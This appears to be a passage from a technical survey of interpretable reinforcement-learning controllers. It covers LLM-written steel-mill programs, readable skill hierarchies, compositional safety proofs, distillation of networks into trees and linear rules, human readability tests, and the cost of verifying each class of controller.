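Language models can also write programmatic policies. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write controllers for a simulated steel-rolling mill. At each pass, the controller chooses how much to reduce the slab's thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Gemini proposes three strategies, picks one and writes it as a Python function. A simulator runs the function on eight jobs and returns detailed scores, which Gemini uses to revise the code. This is search rather than distillation, because no neural controller serves as a teacher.

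The best program over 52 runs and 730 rounds scored 55.5 on the eight jobs, against 41.0 for a simple hand-written controller. On 81 other jobs, it scored 60.9 against 46.7 but exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the hand-written controller. Siboni and colleagues did not compare it with a neural policy.

The best program is readable, but someone who skimmed it might think the controller was more cautious than it is. Its first branch completes the reduction in one pass whenever the remaining thickness is within the permitted reduction. A later branch, labelled as conservative, splits the same final reduction into two gentler passes, but it never runs because the first branch has already handled every such case.

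An automatic audit checked 174 of the generated programs in a median of 0.05 seconds each. It combined checks of the code's structure, proofs by the Z3 solver and tests on 207 inputs. For all 174 programs, Z3 proved three one-step properties: the requested reduction never takes the slab below its target thickness, never exceeds the permitted limit and is never negative. These proofs cover only executions that finish without an error.

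The best program passed the audit but failed to finish 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one, the slab was 5.400015 mm thick and the target was 2 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm exceeded the 3.4 mm limit, so the finishing branch did not apply. Another branch output a reduction of 0.5 mm, but the simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm. The slab stayed the same thickness, and the program repeated the same output until the episode ended. All three proved properties held throughout because none of them required progress. Siboni and colleagues suggest adding a rule that the controller must output a reduction of at least 1 mm whenever that much remains and the limits allow it.

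An early version of the audit software reported proofs for 63 programs, including the best one, that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. These proofs were invalid because the software treated the reduction as a constant wherever it couldn't translate the code. After the repair, Z3 could not prove or disprove this property for any of the 174 programs.

*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) searches for programs without a language model, using one only afterwards to explain a finished program in words. Its method, ProRL, makes random changes to a program's structure and tunes its numbers by Bayesian optimisation, as NDPS does but without a teacher. The task is to assign jobs to machines in a factory so that the last job finishes as early as possible. Each program is a small oblique tree whose leaves call established scheduling rules, such as "shortest processing time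 first". The tree's tests use five summary measures, including the share of machines that are free.

Hu and colleagues compared ProRL with a network trained by reinforcement learning to choose among the same five rules. On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, schedules were longer than the best known by 1.0% for ProRL, 7.1% for the network and 7.7% for the best single rule on each problem. ProRL did better than the network in all 16 groups of problems, even when it trained for 100 episodes and the network for 10,000. The reward arrives only when the schedule is complete, so it is hard for the network to learn which choices helped.

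A stronger neural method, which builds whole schedules and keeps the best of many samples, beat ProRL in 12 of the 16 groups. ProRL also trains a new program for each problem and scores it on that same problem. Its results therefore show that short programs can encode good schedules, but not that a program trained on one problem would work well on another.

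## Hierarchies with a readable top level and neural skills below

Hu and colleagues' scheduling trees are readable at both levels because the tree picks a rule that anyone can follow, such as "shortest processing time first". Moving the joints of a robot arm is much harder to write as short rules, so some researchers make only the upper level readable. A tree or a short list of rules picks a skill, which is a reusable piece of behaviour such as opening a drawer, and a neural controller produces the motor commands for it. According to *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026), the upper level of a hierarchical controller is often a network too, which is flexible but can need a lot of data.

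A hierarchy with neural skills is readable only down to the skills, which are networks. In the parking controller of Inala and colleagues, by contrast, each mode is itself a rule, such as "reverse to the right".

### How SkillTree learns its skills and its tree

A plain tree for a robot arm would have to output several continuous commands at every time step. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SkillTree*, give the tree a much smaller job, which is to pick one of 8 or 16 skills every h steps. The method has five stages:

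1. Cut recordings of a robot doing various tasks into segments of h steps. An encoder network turns each segment into a vector.
2. Replace that vector with the nearest entry in a table of K vectors. Each entry stands for one skill.
3. Train a decoder network to reproduce the recorded commands from the current state and the table entry. The decoder becomes the low-level controller.
4. Freeze the decoder and train a soft tree to choose skills on a new task, using a version of soft actor-critic. Each chosen skill runs for h steps, and the tree receives the total reward for those steps.
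5. Run the soft tree for 1,000 episodes, record which skill it chose in which state, and fit an ordinary CART tree to those pairs.

The second stage makes the skills discrete. Suppose the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.2) and the table contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The distances to these entries are 0.22, 1.20 and 1.91, so the segment counts as an example of the first skill, whose entry is closest. During training, two penalties pull the encoder's output and the chosen entry towards each other.

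Random choices of skill would seldom complete a task, so the soft tree in the fourth stage starts from the weights of another soft tree. That earlier tree is trained at the same time as the decoder to predict, from the first state of a segment, which skill comes next in the recording. The fourth stage also penalizes choices that differ greatly from the earlier tree's predictions.

The last stage fits a new hard tree to the soft tree's behaviour instead of using crispification. The finished controller consists of this hard tree, the table of skills and the decoder, which remains a neural network.

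### Results on long tasks

Wen and colleagues tested SkillTree on four simulated robot-arm tasks with 21 to 97 inputs and episodes of 280 to 360 steps. In two kitchen tasks, the arm must complete four subtasks in order, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. The CALVIN task also has four subtasks, including opening a drawer and switching on a light. In the office task, the arm puts objects into containers. The table gives the average number of completed subtasks.

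| Controller | Leaves | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 | CALVIN | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural chooser, continuous skills (SPiRL) | – | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.77 | 1.48 |
| Neural chooser, discrete skills | – | 2.97 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 1.69 |
| Plain tree copied from SPiRL | 949–998 | 2.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| SkillTree, soft | 64 | 2.90 | 2.58 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| SkillTree, hard | 64 | 3.06 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.00 |
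| SkillTree, hard, fitted to good episodes only | 64 | 3.25 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The soft tree did about as well as a network choosing among discrete skills, so making the choice readable reduced performance little. Converting the soft tree to a hard one lowered the average by at most 0.06 subtasks and raised it on two tasks. The results in the last row improve further because Wen and colleagues discarded the soft tree's poorer episodes before fitting the hard tree. A tree of depth 3, with at most eight leaves, still completed 3.03 subtasks in the first kitchen.

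The plain tree's poor results are weaker evidence for the hierarchy than they look, because Wen and colleagues fitted the tree to recorded SPiRL episodes without a DAgger loop. Behaviour cloning of this kind had also produced very poor trees on LunarLander. The plain tree is also the only model in the table trained to imitate a neural network. The hard SkillTree copies a soft tree trained by reinforcement learning, so its scores do not show how well one could distil a neural chooser.

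### What a reader learns from the top level

A leaf of SkillTree contains only the number of a skill. To find out what the numbers mean, Wen and colleagues ran each of the 16 kitchen skills alone and recorded which subtasks it completed. A single skill could complete several subtasks, though it was usually better at some than others. "Skill 7" therefore stands for behavior that varies with the state, not for a fixed subtask such as "open the microwave", and nobody can read the network that produces that behavior. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest explainable low-level controllers as future work.

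Named skills make the tree easier to follow. In *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a tree that picks skills such as "close the microwave" for a real robot. The tree's branches test concepts such as "bread inside microwave", each with a value between 0 and 1 that a network computes from the camera image. In one case the value for that concept was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree chose to open the microwave although the bread was already inside. Setting the value to 1 made the tree choose to close it. The tree made it easy to trace the mistake to the perception network, but the correction fixed only that one decision.

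ConceptTree's score is the share of an episode it gets through before its choices first differ from an expert's. With the previous step's concepts as extra inputs, the tree scored 95%, 85% and 95% on three household tasks, but only 37% on making coffee. A vision-language model that chose skills directly from the images scored 43%, 68%, 20% and 5% on the same tasks. The score doesn't measure whether the robot carried out the skills successfully.

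NEXUS, the method of Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, gives each skill a name and its own reward. A language model drafts the rules and rewards from the game's manual, and a person checks and corrects them. For the Atari game Seaquest, the rules are:

- Surface if oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers.
- Otherwise, fight if an enemy is close.
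- Otherwise, rescue a diver if one is available.
- Otherwise, fight.

These rules contain four conditions. NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose individual actions, needs 16 rules with 46 conditions for the same game. But the count for NEXUS leaves out its neural skills, so part of the reduction comes from moving complexity into those networks. Emunds and colleagues say their claims cover why a skill runs and what it is trained to achieve, but not how it acts. They leave a study with human readers to future work.

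The readable rules affect behaviour. Ordinary networks trained on Seaquest's score mostly shot enemies, as did the network that Kohler and colleagues copied, while NEXUS rescued more divers. When Emunds and colleagues removed all enemies from the game, the versions of NEXUS with written rules did better than before, because with no enemies present those rules no longer sent the submarine to fight. The result was less consistent on Kangaroo, another Atari game, where removing the threats hurt the version that relied on written rules alone.

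A skill's reward shows what its designers wanted it to do, but the trained network may do something else. To know what the skill does without reading its weights, a reader needs a statement about its behaviour that has been tested or proved.

### Proving a hierarchy safe one skill at a time

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, proved such statements for a simulated model of a small racing car. Neural controllers steer the car using distances from 21 laser rays. The track can be any sequence of five kinds of segment: straights above a minimum length, and left or right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. Verifying a whole lap at once was out of reach because the approximation errors in the computed region of reachable states grow with every step. Ivanov and colleagues instead gave each kind of segment an entry region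 and an exit region, which are sets of positions, headings and speeds, and checked three conditions:

- Every state in which the car may start lies in an entry region.
- From every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region within a time limit, without touching a wall or leaving the segment anywhere else.
- Every state in an exit region also lies in the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

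The proofs can then be chained. The car starts in an entry region, so it crosses the first segment safely and leaves it only from the exit region. Every exit region lies inside every entry region, so the car crosses the next segment safely too, and the same argument covers any number of segments in any order. The entry regions act as an inductive invariant, but the car has to be inside one only at the start of each segment, not at every time step.

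The proofs succeed only if the regions are small. On a track 1.5 metres wide, the method found an entry region that is a strip between 0.75 and 0.83 metres from the left wall. The car must be travelling at 2.4 metres per second and heading within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. The verifier used slightly larger regions.

Each turn still required 1,000 separate proofs, one for each small piece of the entry region, and a proof took 6 to 12 hours on average. The four turns together took about 36,500 hours of computing, which Ivanov and colleagues ran on an 80-core machine. The networks themselves accounted for only about 5% of that time. Much of the rest came from the laser readings, because the proof has to branch whenever a ray might hit either of two walls. When the controller received the car's exact position instead of laser readings, a turn needed only 24 proofs of about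 five minutes each. Replacing the neural skills with readable ones might therefore have saved little time, although the networks' sensitivity to small changes also made the approximations worse.

The upper level of this controller is also neural. Six small networks recognise the current segment from the laser readings and choose the controller for it. Ivanov and colleagues do not assume that these networks are right, so the proof for each segment covers the whole controller, including moments when it uses the wrong skill. Verification in parts therefore requires clear boundaries between the parts, but not a readable top level.

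Later studies divide proofs in similar ways. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2024) presents a sequence of certificates for a neural spacecraft controller that together guarantee that it reaches its goal and avoids unsafe behaviour. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) returns to the racing car and checks that the car finishes every segment with the heading it needs for the next. This result assumes that the learned component makes no mistakes.

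### Chaining skills that sometimes fail

If a skill sometimes fails, its contract needs to state how often it must succeed. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) gives each skill a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit and a required probability p. From every entry state, the skill must reach an exit state within the time limit with probability at least p. The paper develops an earlier version, *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021).

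For the skills to fit together, if any exit state of one skill is an entry state of another, all of the first skill's exit states must be. The same skills can then run next, whichever exit state a skill finishes in.

Take an invented example. A robot fetches a cup with five skills in a fixed order: drive to the kitchen, open the cupboard, grasp the cup, close the cupboard and drive back. Suppose each skill reaches its exit condition with probability at least 0.98 from every allowed entry state. The probability that everything has gone well so far is then at least 0.98 after one skill, 0.960 after two, 0.941 after three, 0.922 after four and

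0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

after all five. With 20 such skills, the guarantee would fall to about 0.67.

The multiplication is valid because the bound of 0.98 holds from every state in which the previous skill may successfully finish. The skills do not have to be independent, but the state description must include everything that affects the next skill, such as how much earlier skills have drained the battery.

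A skill can have an average success rate of 0.98 over its entry states and still fail every time it follows a particular skill. Suppose grasping always works from 98% of its entry states and never from the other 2%, in which the cupboard door is only half open. If the previous skill always leaves the door half open, the robot will never get the cup.

Neary and colleagues prove that the chaining is correct for any plan built from such skills, but in their experiments they only estimate each skill's probability of success and do not prove it. They run each skill 300 times from randomly chosen entry states and use the share of successes, the same kind of average that failed in the cup example. They acknowledge that the estimates are rough, especially when there are infinitely many entry states. In their first experiment, the predicted success of the whole system closely matched its measured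 success, so the estimates were good enough for planning there.

In that experiment, an agent has to cross a labyrinth of rooms, some containing lava, with a success probability of at least 0.95. Each skill is a network that crosses one room. The planner first chose the shortest route, which passes through the lava rooms, and required one of the skills on it to succeed with probability 0.97. After 500,000 training steps that skill had reached only 0.88, because the agent's moves sometimes slip. The planner then switched to a longer route that avoids the lava and uses five other skills, each required to succeed with probability of about 0.99. If all five do, the agent completes the route with probability of about 0.99⁵, or 0.951, just above the required 0.95.

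This method learned the task in under two million training steps. A single network needed about 30 million, but it did not receive the entry and exit conditions. Neary and colleagues also reused skills across four labyrinths built from the same rooms. For the last one, the planner assembled a route entirely from existing skills and predicted that the route would meet the 0.95 requirement before the agent took any steps there.

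### Can contracts replace readable skills?

If the skill "turn right" comes with a proof that it takes the car from any entry state to the exit region without touching a wall, a reader may not need to know how it steers, because the proof guarantees that the skill does what its name describes. A reader can then understand the whole controller from the top level and a page of contracts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends reasoning this way about systems with neural and symbolic parts, by verifying each component separately and then checking that its guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the components that depend on it.

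Engineers can write such contracts precisely in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Its "until" operator requires one condition to hold at every moment until another becomes true (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). The contract for a turn is then "no contact with a wall until the car is in the exit region".

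This seems a good answer when the reader mainly wants assurance, but a contract covers only what its author wrote down. A skill that switched its motors back and forth as rapidly as Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole-balancing tree could satisfy the contract for a turn and still wear out the car. Contracts also help little with diagnosis. An engineer can see from the 0.88 for the lava room that the skill is not good enough, but not what the network does wrong.

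The readable hierarchies do not yet have such contracts. *SkillTree*, *ConceptTree* and NEXUS report test results but no proofs about their skills. Contracts would also be harder to write for SkillTree and NEXUS because of how they switch skills. SkillTree chooses a skill every h steps, whether or not the current one has finished, and NEXUS chooses one at every step. An exit condition is of little use when a skill may be replaced before meeting it. A contract for SkillTree would instead have to show that, from every safe state in which the tree picks a given skill, running that skill for h steps is safe and ends in a state from which the tree's next choice is also safe.

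## How the classes compare on return and readability

Most studies so far introduce one kind of surrogate and compare it with a few others. Each study uses its own teachers, tasks and ways of counting size, so the results can't be ranked directly across studies.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of two classes uses the same teacher, task version, training data, fitting procedure and size budget for both. It repeats each fit with several random seeds and puts the returns on a common scale, such as recovered return. The return must also be measured on the same model that people read.

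The same surrogate can look strong or weak depending on which teacher it is compared with. The surrogate in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) earned a return of 155 on the continuous LunarLander. That is 96% of its own teacher's 162, but only 59% of the 262 earned by Ringer and Tokic's teacher.

The ranking of the classes can also change with the network being copied. Qian and colleagues copied three networks, trained by different algorithms, on the discrete LunarLander. For one network, a logistic regression kept 99% of the return and a decision tree 82%. For another, the tree kept 55% and the regression 45%. For the third, the weak teacher described earlier, the regression was far ahead. In the two Atari games they tested, one of the networks chose the same action at every step, so the comparison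 was uninformative.

Studies also use the same task and algorithm names for different things. A CartPole episode lasts at most 200 steps in some studies and 500 in others. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* refits CART and VIPER inside its own test software to make the comparison fair, but its teacher has no Q-function. Its version of VIPER therefore weights each state by the gap between the teacher's two highest action scores. Bastani and colleagues had suggested a different substitute, so two trees labelled VIPER may come from different procedures.

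*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) fits two hard trees (one plain, one oblique), a soft tree and a network to the same data about bridge maintenance. The soft tree classified almost as well as the network and clearly better than both hard trees. But the models differed in size, and the soft tree and the network needed more than 400 parameters, so the test doesn't show whether the soft tree's advantage over the hard trees came from its form or its size. The test also didn't measure return.

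Papers sometimes report returns for a larger model than the one they show readers. Qian and colleagues print their LunarLander trees cut to depth three so that people can read them, but the published returns come from the full trees.

### Forty thousand copies of ready-made networks

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) meets most of these conditions for four families of simple model. It copies ready-made teacher networks from a public collection into 15 kinds of student: a linear rule, axis-aligned trees with five size limits from 4 to 128 nodes, oblique trees with the same limits, and small neural networks of four sizes. The 16 tasks are eight classic control problems, four simulated robot control problems, and four Atari games that use object descriptions as input instead of pixels.

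They compared behaviour cloning, DAgger and, where the teacher allowed it, DAgger with VIPER's weighting, using 50,000 or 100,000 samples per fit. They repeated the fits up to 50 times, which produced about 40,000 surrogates. Around 35,000 were for classic control and only 400 for Atari, so the Atari results rest on much less evidence.

DAgger recovered more return than behaviour cloning on both classic control and the robot tasks. Students almost always matched their teachers on classic control, but on average they fell short on the robot tasks and Atari. Small networks did best on classic control, and trees on Atari.

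Kohler and colleagues measure readability by simulatability, which is how easily a person could work through a model. This includes both working out the action for a single state and reading the whole model. In a large tree, the action for a single state is easy to work out because each state follows only one path, but the whole tree is hard to read. They estimate the difficulty of working out a single action by the time a computer takes to choose it, and the difficulty of reading the whole model by the program's size in bytes.

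Both measurements depend on how someone wrote the program. A call to a software library can hide a thousand multiplications in one line. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote every surrogate as plain Python, with each operation written out in sequence. In this form, their linear controller for MountainCar computes three scores from the car's position x and velocity v:

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
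- do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

At x = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the controller pushes right. Without the rewriting, models of the same class got almost the same readability score regardless of parameter count.

After the rewriting, trees were more readable than networks by running time, but by program size a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The running-time result agrees with earlier user studies of classification models, though running time probably understates how much harder linear rules and oblique tests are for people. Python multiplies two numbers about as quickly as it compares them, whereas a person can compare 0.41 with 0.38 at a glance but needs much longer to multiply them.

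The comparison of return and readability uses the best surrogate from each class, rerun for 100 new episodes to reduce the effect of luck on the selection. No class gave the best trade-off on every task. A small network was best on LunarLander and a tree was best on Pong, where some of the less readable models also had lower returns.

Fairly readable surrogates solved Pong and HalfCheetah, which have 20 and 17 inputs, but none of the baselines solved Seaquest, which has 180. However, the threshold for "solved" can be low. For HalfCheetah it was 3,000, while the ready-made network in Ringer and Tokic's study scored 8,898.

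The number of inputs was also the most important feature when Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict readability from a task's features. It accounted for 81% of total feature importance when they measured readability by time, and 36% when they measured it by program size.

The study leaves out mixtures, soft trees and programs with memory. It would also need a new way to measure programs with loops, because the length of a loop written out step by step depends on how many times it repeats. Its test of verification time covers only the small networks, because trees need different software.

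### Linear regions copied from a network

Deproost and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence, because they distilled a network into separate linear rules. Each rule has a central point and applies to all states that are closer to that point than to any other. The method begins with one rule for all states and repeats three steps:

1. Fit each rule to the teacher's actions in its region.
2. Among the states far enough from the region's central point, find those where the rule's action has the lowest value according to the teacher's Q-function.
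3. Group these states into clusters and start a new region at the centre of each cluster.

The table gives averages over 20 runs, along with a version that places new regions at random.

| Task | Teacher return | Return | Regions | Return, random placement | Regions, random placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar (continuous) | 93.7 | 90.8 | 6 | 91.9 | 14 |
| LunarLander (continuous) | 161.8 | 154.8 | 56 | 160.8 | 152 |
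| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 117 | 195.1 | 364 |

Using the Q-function to place regions cut their number by more than half and reduced return only slightly on the first two tasks. On BipedalWalker, the surrogate kept only 72% of the teacher's return. Having too few regions can't fully explain the loss, since the version with 364 regions did worse and a directly trained DTSemNet tree reached a return of 310 with 64 linear leaves. The data may be part of the cause, because Deproost and colleagues used only the teacher's own episodes, without a DAgger loop.

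The second step may also put regions in unhelpful places. A state can have a low value because the robot is already falling and no action would save it. VIPER avoids this problem by comparing the values of different actions in the same state.

The individual rules are easy to use. In a MountainCar surrogate with three regions, a car standing still at x = −0.6 is closest to the point (−0.573, 0), whose rule sets the force to −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567. This gives −0.46, so the car backs up the left slope to gain momentum. But each BipedalWalker region has 24 coordinates and 100 weights, for a total of about 14,500 numbers across all regions. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the borders between regions may be too complex to give a reader any insight.

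### How far a distilled tree can shrink

Ringer and Tokic approached size from the other direction, by measuring how much they could cut from their distilled trees before the return fell. They tried limiting the depth, and turning a node into a leaf when one action dominated its data. A third method, which did best on most tasks, cuts the nodes that the controller seldom uses:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
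2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes, and merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
4. If the return has fallen too far, put the batch back and try each half of it separately.

The last step matters because a rarely used node may contain an emergency manoeuvre. The method limits both the loss from each cut and the total loss. Suppose a tree has a return of 200, each cut may lower the return by at most 10 points, and the return may never fall below 140. If the first cut lowers the return to 192, the next tree must have a return of at least 182. Small losses can add up until the return reaches 140.

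On the continuous LunarLander, pruning gave these results:

| Leaves | Return | Share of teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236 | 90% |
| 654 | 219 | 83% |
| 126 | 164 | 62% |
| 116 | 138 | 52% |
| 32 | 206 | 78% |
| 31 | 168 | 64% |
| 29 | 185 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves kept 87% of the original tree's return with 3% of its leaves, and it passed the 200 points that count as solving the task. But the 31-leaf tree earned 38 points less. Returns varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of about 90 to 160 points, so the 32-leaf tree's higher score is probably partly due to chance.

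The figure is more believable because Paleja and colleagues' two trees of the same size, one fitted by DAgger and one trained directly, also earned a little under 200 points on this task.

On most of the ten tasks, the return held steady during early pruning and then dropped sharply. Pruning the CartPole tree from eight leaves to six did not reduce its performance, and pruning briefly improved the return on Acrobot. Ringer and Tokic caution that leaf count is only a rough guide to readability, because a larger tree with familiar inputs may be easier to follow than a smaller one with obscure inputs. They did not test their trees with readers.

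### Asking people to work out the action

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested readability with 34 people and three controllers for a simulated car: an ICCT drawn as a tree, an ICCT written out as a paragraph of rules, and a neural network. Participants received each model with a list of input values and had to calculate its acceleration and lane-change commands. They did this three times per model, giving six answers for each.

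People calculated the tree's commands more accurately than the network's. They were faster with both the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire. The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any of these measures, so the rules seem to have helped more than drawing them as a tree.

Two other predictions failed. People did not get better with practice, and seeing a picture of the traffic did not make the models more interpretable. People were fastest and most accurate on the first trial, perhaps because they grew tired or because the first questions were easier. The main results were similar on a multi-lane ring road and on a model of the I-94 highway in Michigan, but each participant saw only one of these roads, so fewer than 34 people were tested on each.

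The study covers only the first sense of simulatability, because participants calculated single commands and didn't have to explain the whole controller, predict a journey or find a fault. It compared the ICCT only with a neural network, which is about the hardest model to calculate by hand, so the results don't show whether people prefer an ICCT to a plain tree or a mixture. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how depth and the number of inputs per rule affect interpretability.

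Qian and colleagues report a similar test in which 50 people worked out a decision tree's actions in the Atari game MsPacman, but they tested no other model for comparison. The test questions also seem to belong to a different tree. The questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, while the worked example for the published tree compares features 13, 7 and 11 with thresholds of about 20 or less. The values fit the tree in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach with 30 participants.

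A participant can also work out that tree's action correctly without learning anything about how the agent plays. The tree's inputs are numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and none of them has a known meaning, so a participant can get the right answer just by comparing feature 12 with a threshold.

### Mixtures, soft trees and programs

No one has run such a study on the richer classes, but counting the tests a reader must follow gives a rough idea of readability. In a balanced plain tree with 1,024 leaves, a reader follows ten tests to find one action and must read 1,023 to cover the whole tree.

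A hard mixture always requires the whole gate but only one expert. To work out one set of motor commands from SMoSE's Walker2d controller, a person would use 252 of the 1,008 weights, or a quarter of the model, with a multiplication for each. In the best LunarLander mixture of Vasić and colleagues, the experts are single actions, so a person needs every weight each time.

In a soft tree that averages its leaves, the two senses coincide, because working out a single action requires evaluating every test and every leaf.

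Programs with memory can be short but hard to simulate by hand. The racing program's accelerator rule is only a few lines long, but a person needs the last five engine-speed readings to calculate one command. To simulate the parking controller, a person needs to know its current mode, which no sensor measures. Loops make simulation even harder, since a three-line loop may run for hundreds of steps.

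Kohler and colleagues note that, with any controller, an operator may have to work through the model again at every step of an episode. They also measured computing time over whole episodes, and the trade-offs between return and readability stayed the same. However, total computing time does not measure whether a person can foresee where the controller's actions will lead.

### The classes side by side

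The table below reports results on LunarLander, or on another task if a class has no LunarLander result with a network for comparison. Each row gives the class's best such result, except the linear-regions row, which uses the version with fewer regions.

| Class | Source | Task | Return / network's return | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tree | Ringer and Tokic | LunarLander (continuous) | 236 / 262 | 1,024 leaves | Distilled |
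| Mixture of expert trees | Vasić and colleagues | LunarLander (discrete) | 248 / 191 | 7 one-leaf experts, 63 gate weights | Distilled |
| Linear rules, nearest-point regions | Deproost and colleagues | LunarLander (continuous) | 155 / 162 | 56 regions, about 1,450 numbers | Distilled |
| Linear rules, learned router | *SMoSE* | Walker2d | 4,224 / 4,358 | 8 rules, 1,008 weights | Trained directly |
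| Soft tree, constant leaves | Paleja and colleagues | LunarLander (continuous) | 226 / 298 | 8 leaves, 86 parameters | Trained directly |
| Hard tree, linear leaves | Paleja and colleagues | LunarLander (continuous) | 300 / 298 | 8 leaves, 165 parameters | Trained directly |
| Oblique tree | Panda and colleagues | LunarLander (discrete) | 252 / 245 | 32 leaves, 279 numbers in tests | Trained directly |
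| Program with stored readings | Verma and colleagues | Racing, easier track | 115 / 118 | One short program per command | Distilled |
| Readable tree over neural skills | Wen and colleagues | Kitchen 1 (subtasks completed) | 3.25 / 3.08 | 64 leaves plus a neural decoder | Copied from a directly trained soft tree |

The network is the teacher in rows for distilled models and a separately trained benchmark in the others. The oblique tree's benchmark is also similar in size to the tree, which makes it easier to match than a large network. The returns are not normalized against random play because few of the studies report a random policy's return.

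Even the LunarLander rows can't be read as a ranking, because the networks' returns range from 162 to 298. A model that beats a weak network may be worse than a model that falls short of a strong network. The linear-leaf tree has only 165 parameters and the highest return in the continuous version, but no one has shown that imitating a network would produce it.

Controllers with similar returns can also differ in how safely they drive. Paleja and colleagues tested five ICCTs with 15 to 69 parameters on the simulated I-94, and their returns ranged from 859 to 911. Over ten episodes, the best one made no unsafe lane changes, while the others made between 7 and 30. The largest network, with 71,426 parameters, had a return of 897, with three unsafe lane changes, two hard brakes and a braking event severe enough to count as a collision.

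The most useful missing experiment would fit the richer classes to the public teachers that Kohler and colleagues used, with the same DAgger data and size limits. Researchers could add at least two of these classes, mixtures of expert trees and DTSemNet, to the 15 baselines without a new learning method.

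## What each class asks of a verifier

How hard a surrogate is to verify depends mainly on the shape of the regions where a single rule applies and on how often the system crosses between regions, so the number of leaves or weights is a poor guide.

### One step as a formula

A leaf of an axis-aligned tree covers a box, because each test on the path to it bounds one input. An oblique tree tests linear inequalities in several inputs, so its leaves cover regions with flat, slanted sides. In a hard mixture of expert trees, the gate divides the states by comparing linear scores, and each expert's tree then divides its share into boxes.

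An SMT solver can treat all three the same way. Suppose the physical system is linear, so the next state is As + Bu for state s and command u. A leaf with a constant command uᵢ then moves the system to As + Buᵢ, and a leaf with a linear rule u = Kᵢs moves it to (A + BKᵢ)s. In both cases, the next state is a linear function of the current state within each region.

Bastani and colleagues write one statement per region for each time step: if the state lies in region i, the next state is the one that region's rule produces. They add the start set and the opposite of the property, and Z3 then looks for a counterexample, as it did for the CartPole mixtures. (Their printed formula joins the statements with "or", which would allow any next state at all. It needs "and".)

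A soft tree that averages its leaves uses one formula for all states, but that formula multiplies sigmoids together, so it can't be expressed in linear arithmetic. A program with modes or stored readings needs extra variables to represent them, because its next command depends on them as well as on the sensors.

| Surrogate | Where one rule applies | Over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned tree, 8 leaves | A box | Up to 8¹⁰ leaf sequences |
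| Oblique tree, 8 leaves | A region with slanted sides | Up to 8¹⁰ leaf sequences |
| Hard mixture, 2 experts with 4 leaves each | A box cut by one slanted boundary | Up to 8¹⁰ leaf sequences |
| Soft tree of depth 3, averaged | Everywhere | 1 case with 70 sigmoids |
| Program with modes | A region for each branch of each mode | Grows with branches, modes and loop passes |

### Ten steps in closed loop

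A controller with eight leaves can apply any of eight rules at each step, so ten steps allow up to 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 rule sequences. Two experts with four leaves each give the same count, since there are again eight rules to choose from at each step.

A soft tree of depth 3 has seven internal nodes, each with one sigmoid, so ten steps involve 70 sigmoids and no branching. But each step's command affects the state that enters the next step's sigmoids, so the formula is nested ten deep. If the tree chooses between two discrete actions, the controller must also pick the larger of two sums at each step, which reintroduces branching, with up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases.

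A solver avoids listing a billion sequences by ruling out many at once. If it finds that the system can't be in leaf 3 at the first step and leaf 7 at the second, it records that fact and skips all 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, sequences that begin with this pair. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) contrasts this one-shot approach, which puts all the steps into a single formula, with recursive reachability, which computes the reachable states a few steps at a time. The recursive approach is often more tractable, but its errors can accumulate across stages.

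Recursive methods avoid most sequences because a small set of states usually reaches only one or two leaves. If the set reaches several leaves with the same action, the verifier doesn't have to split it.

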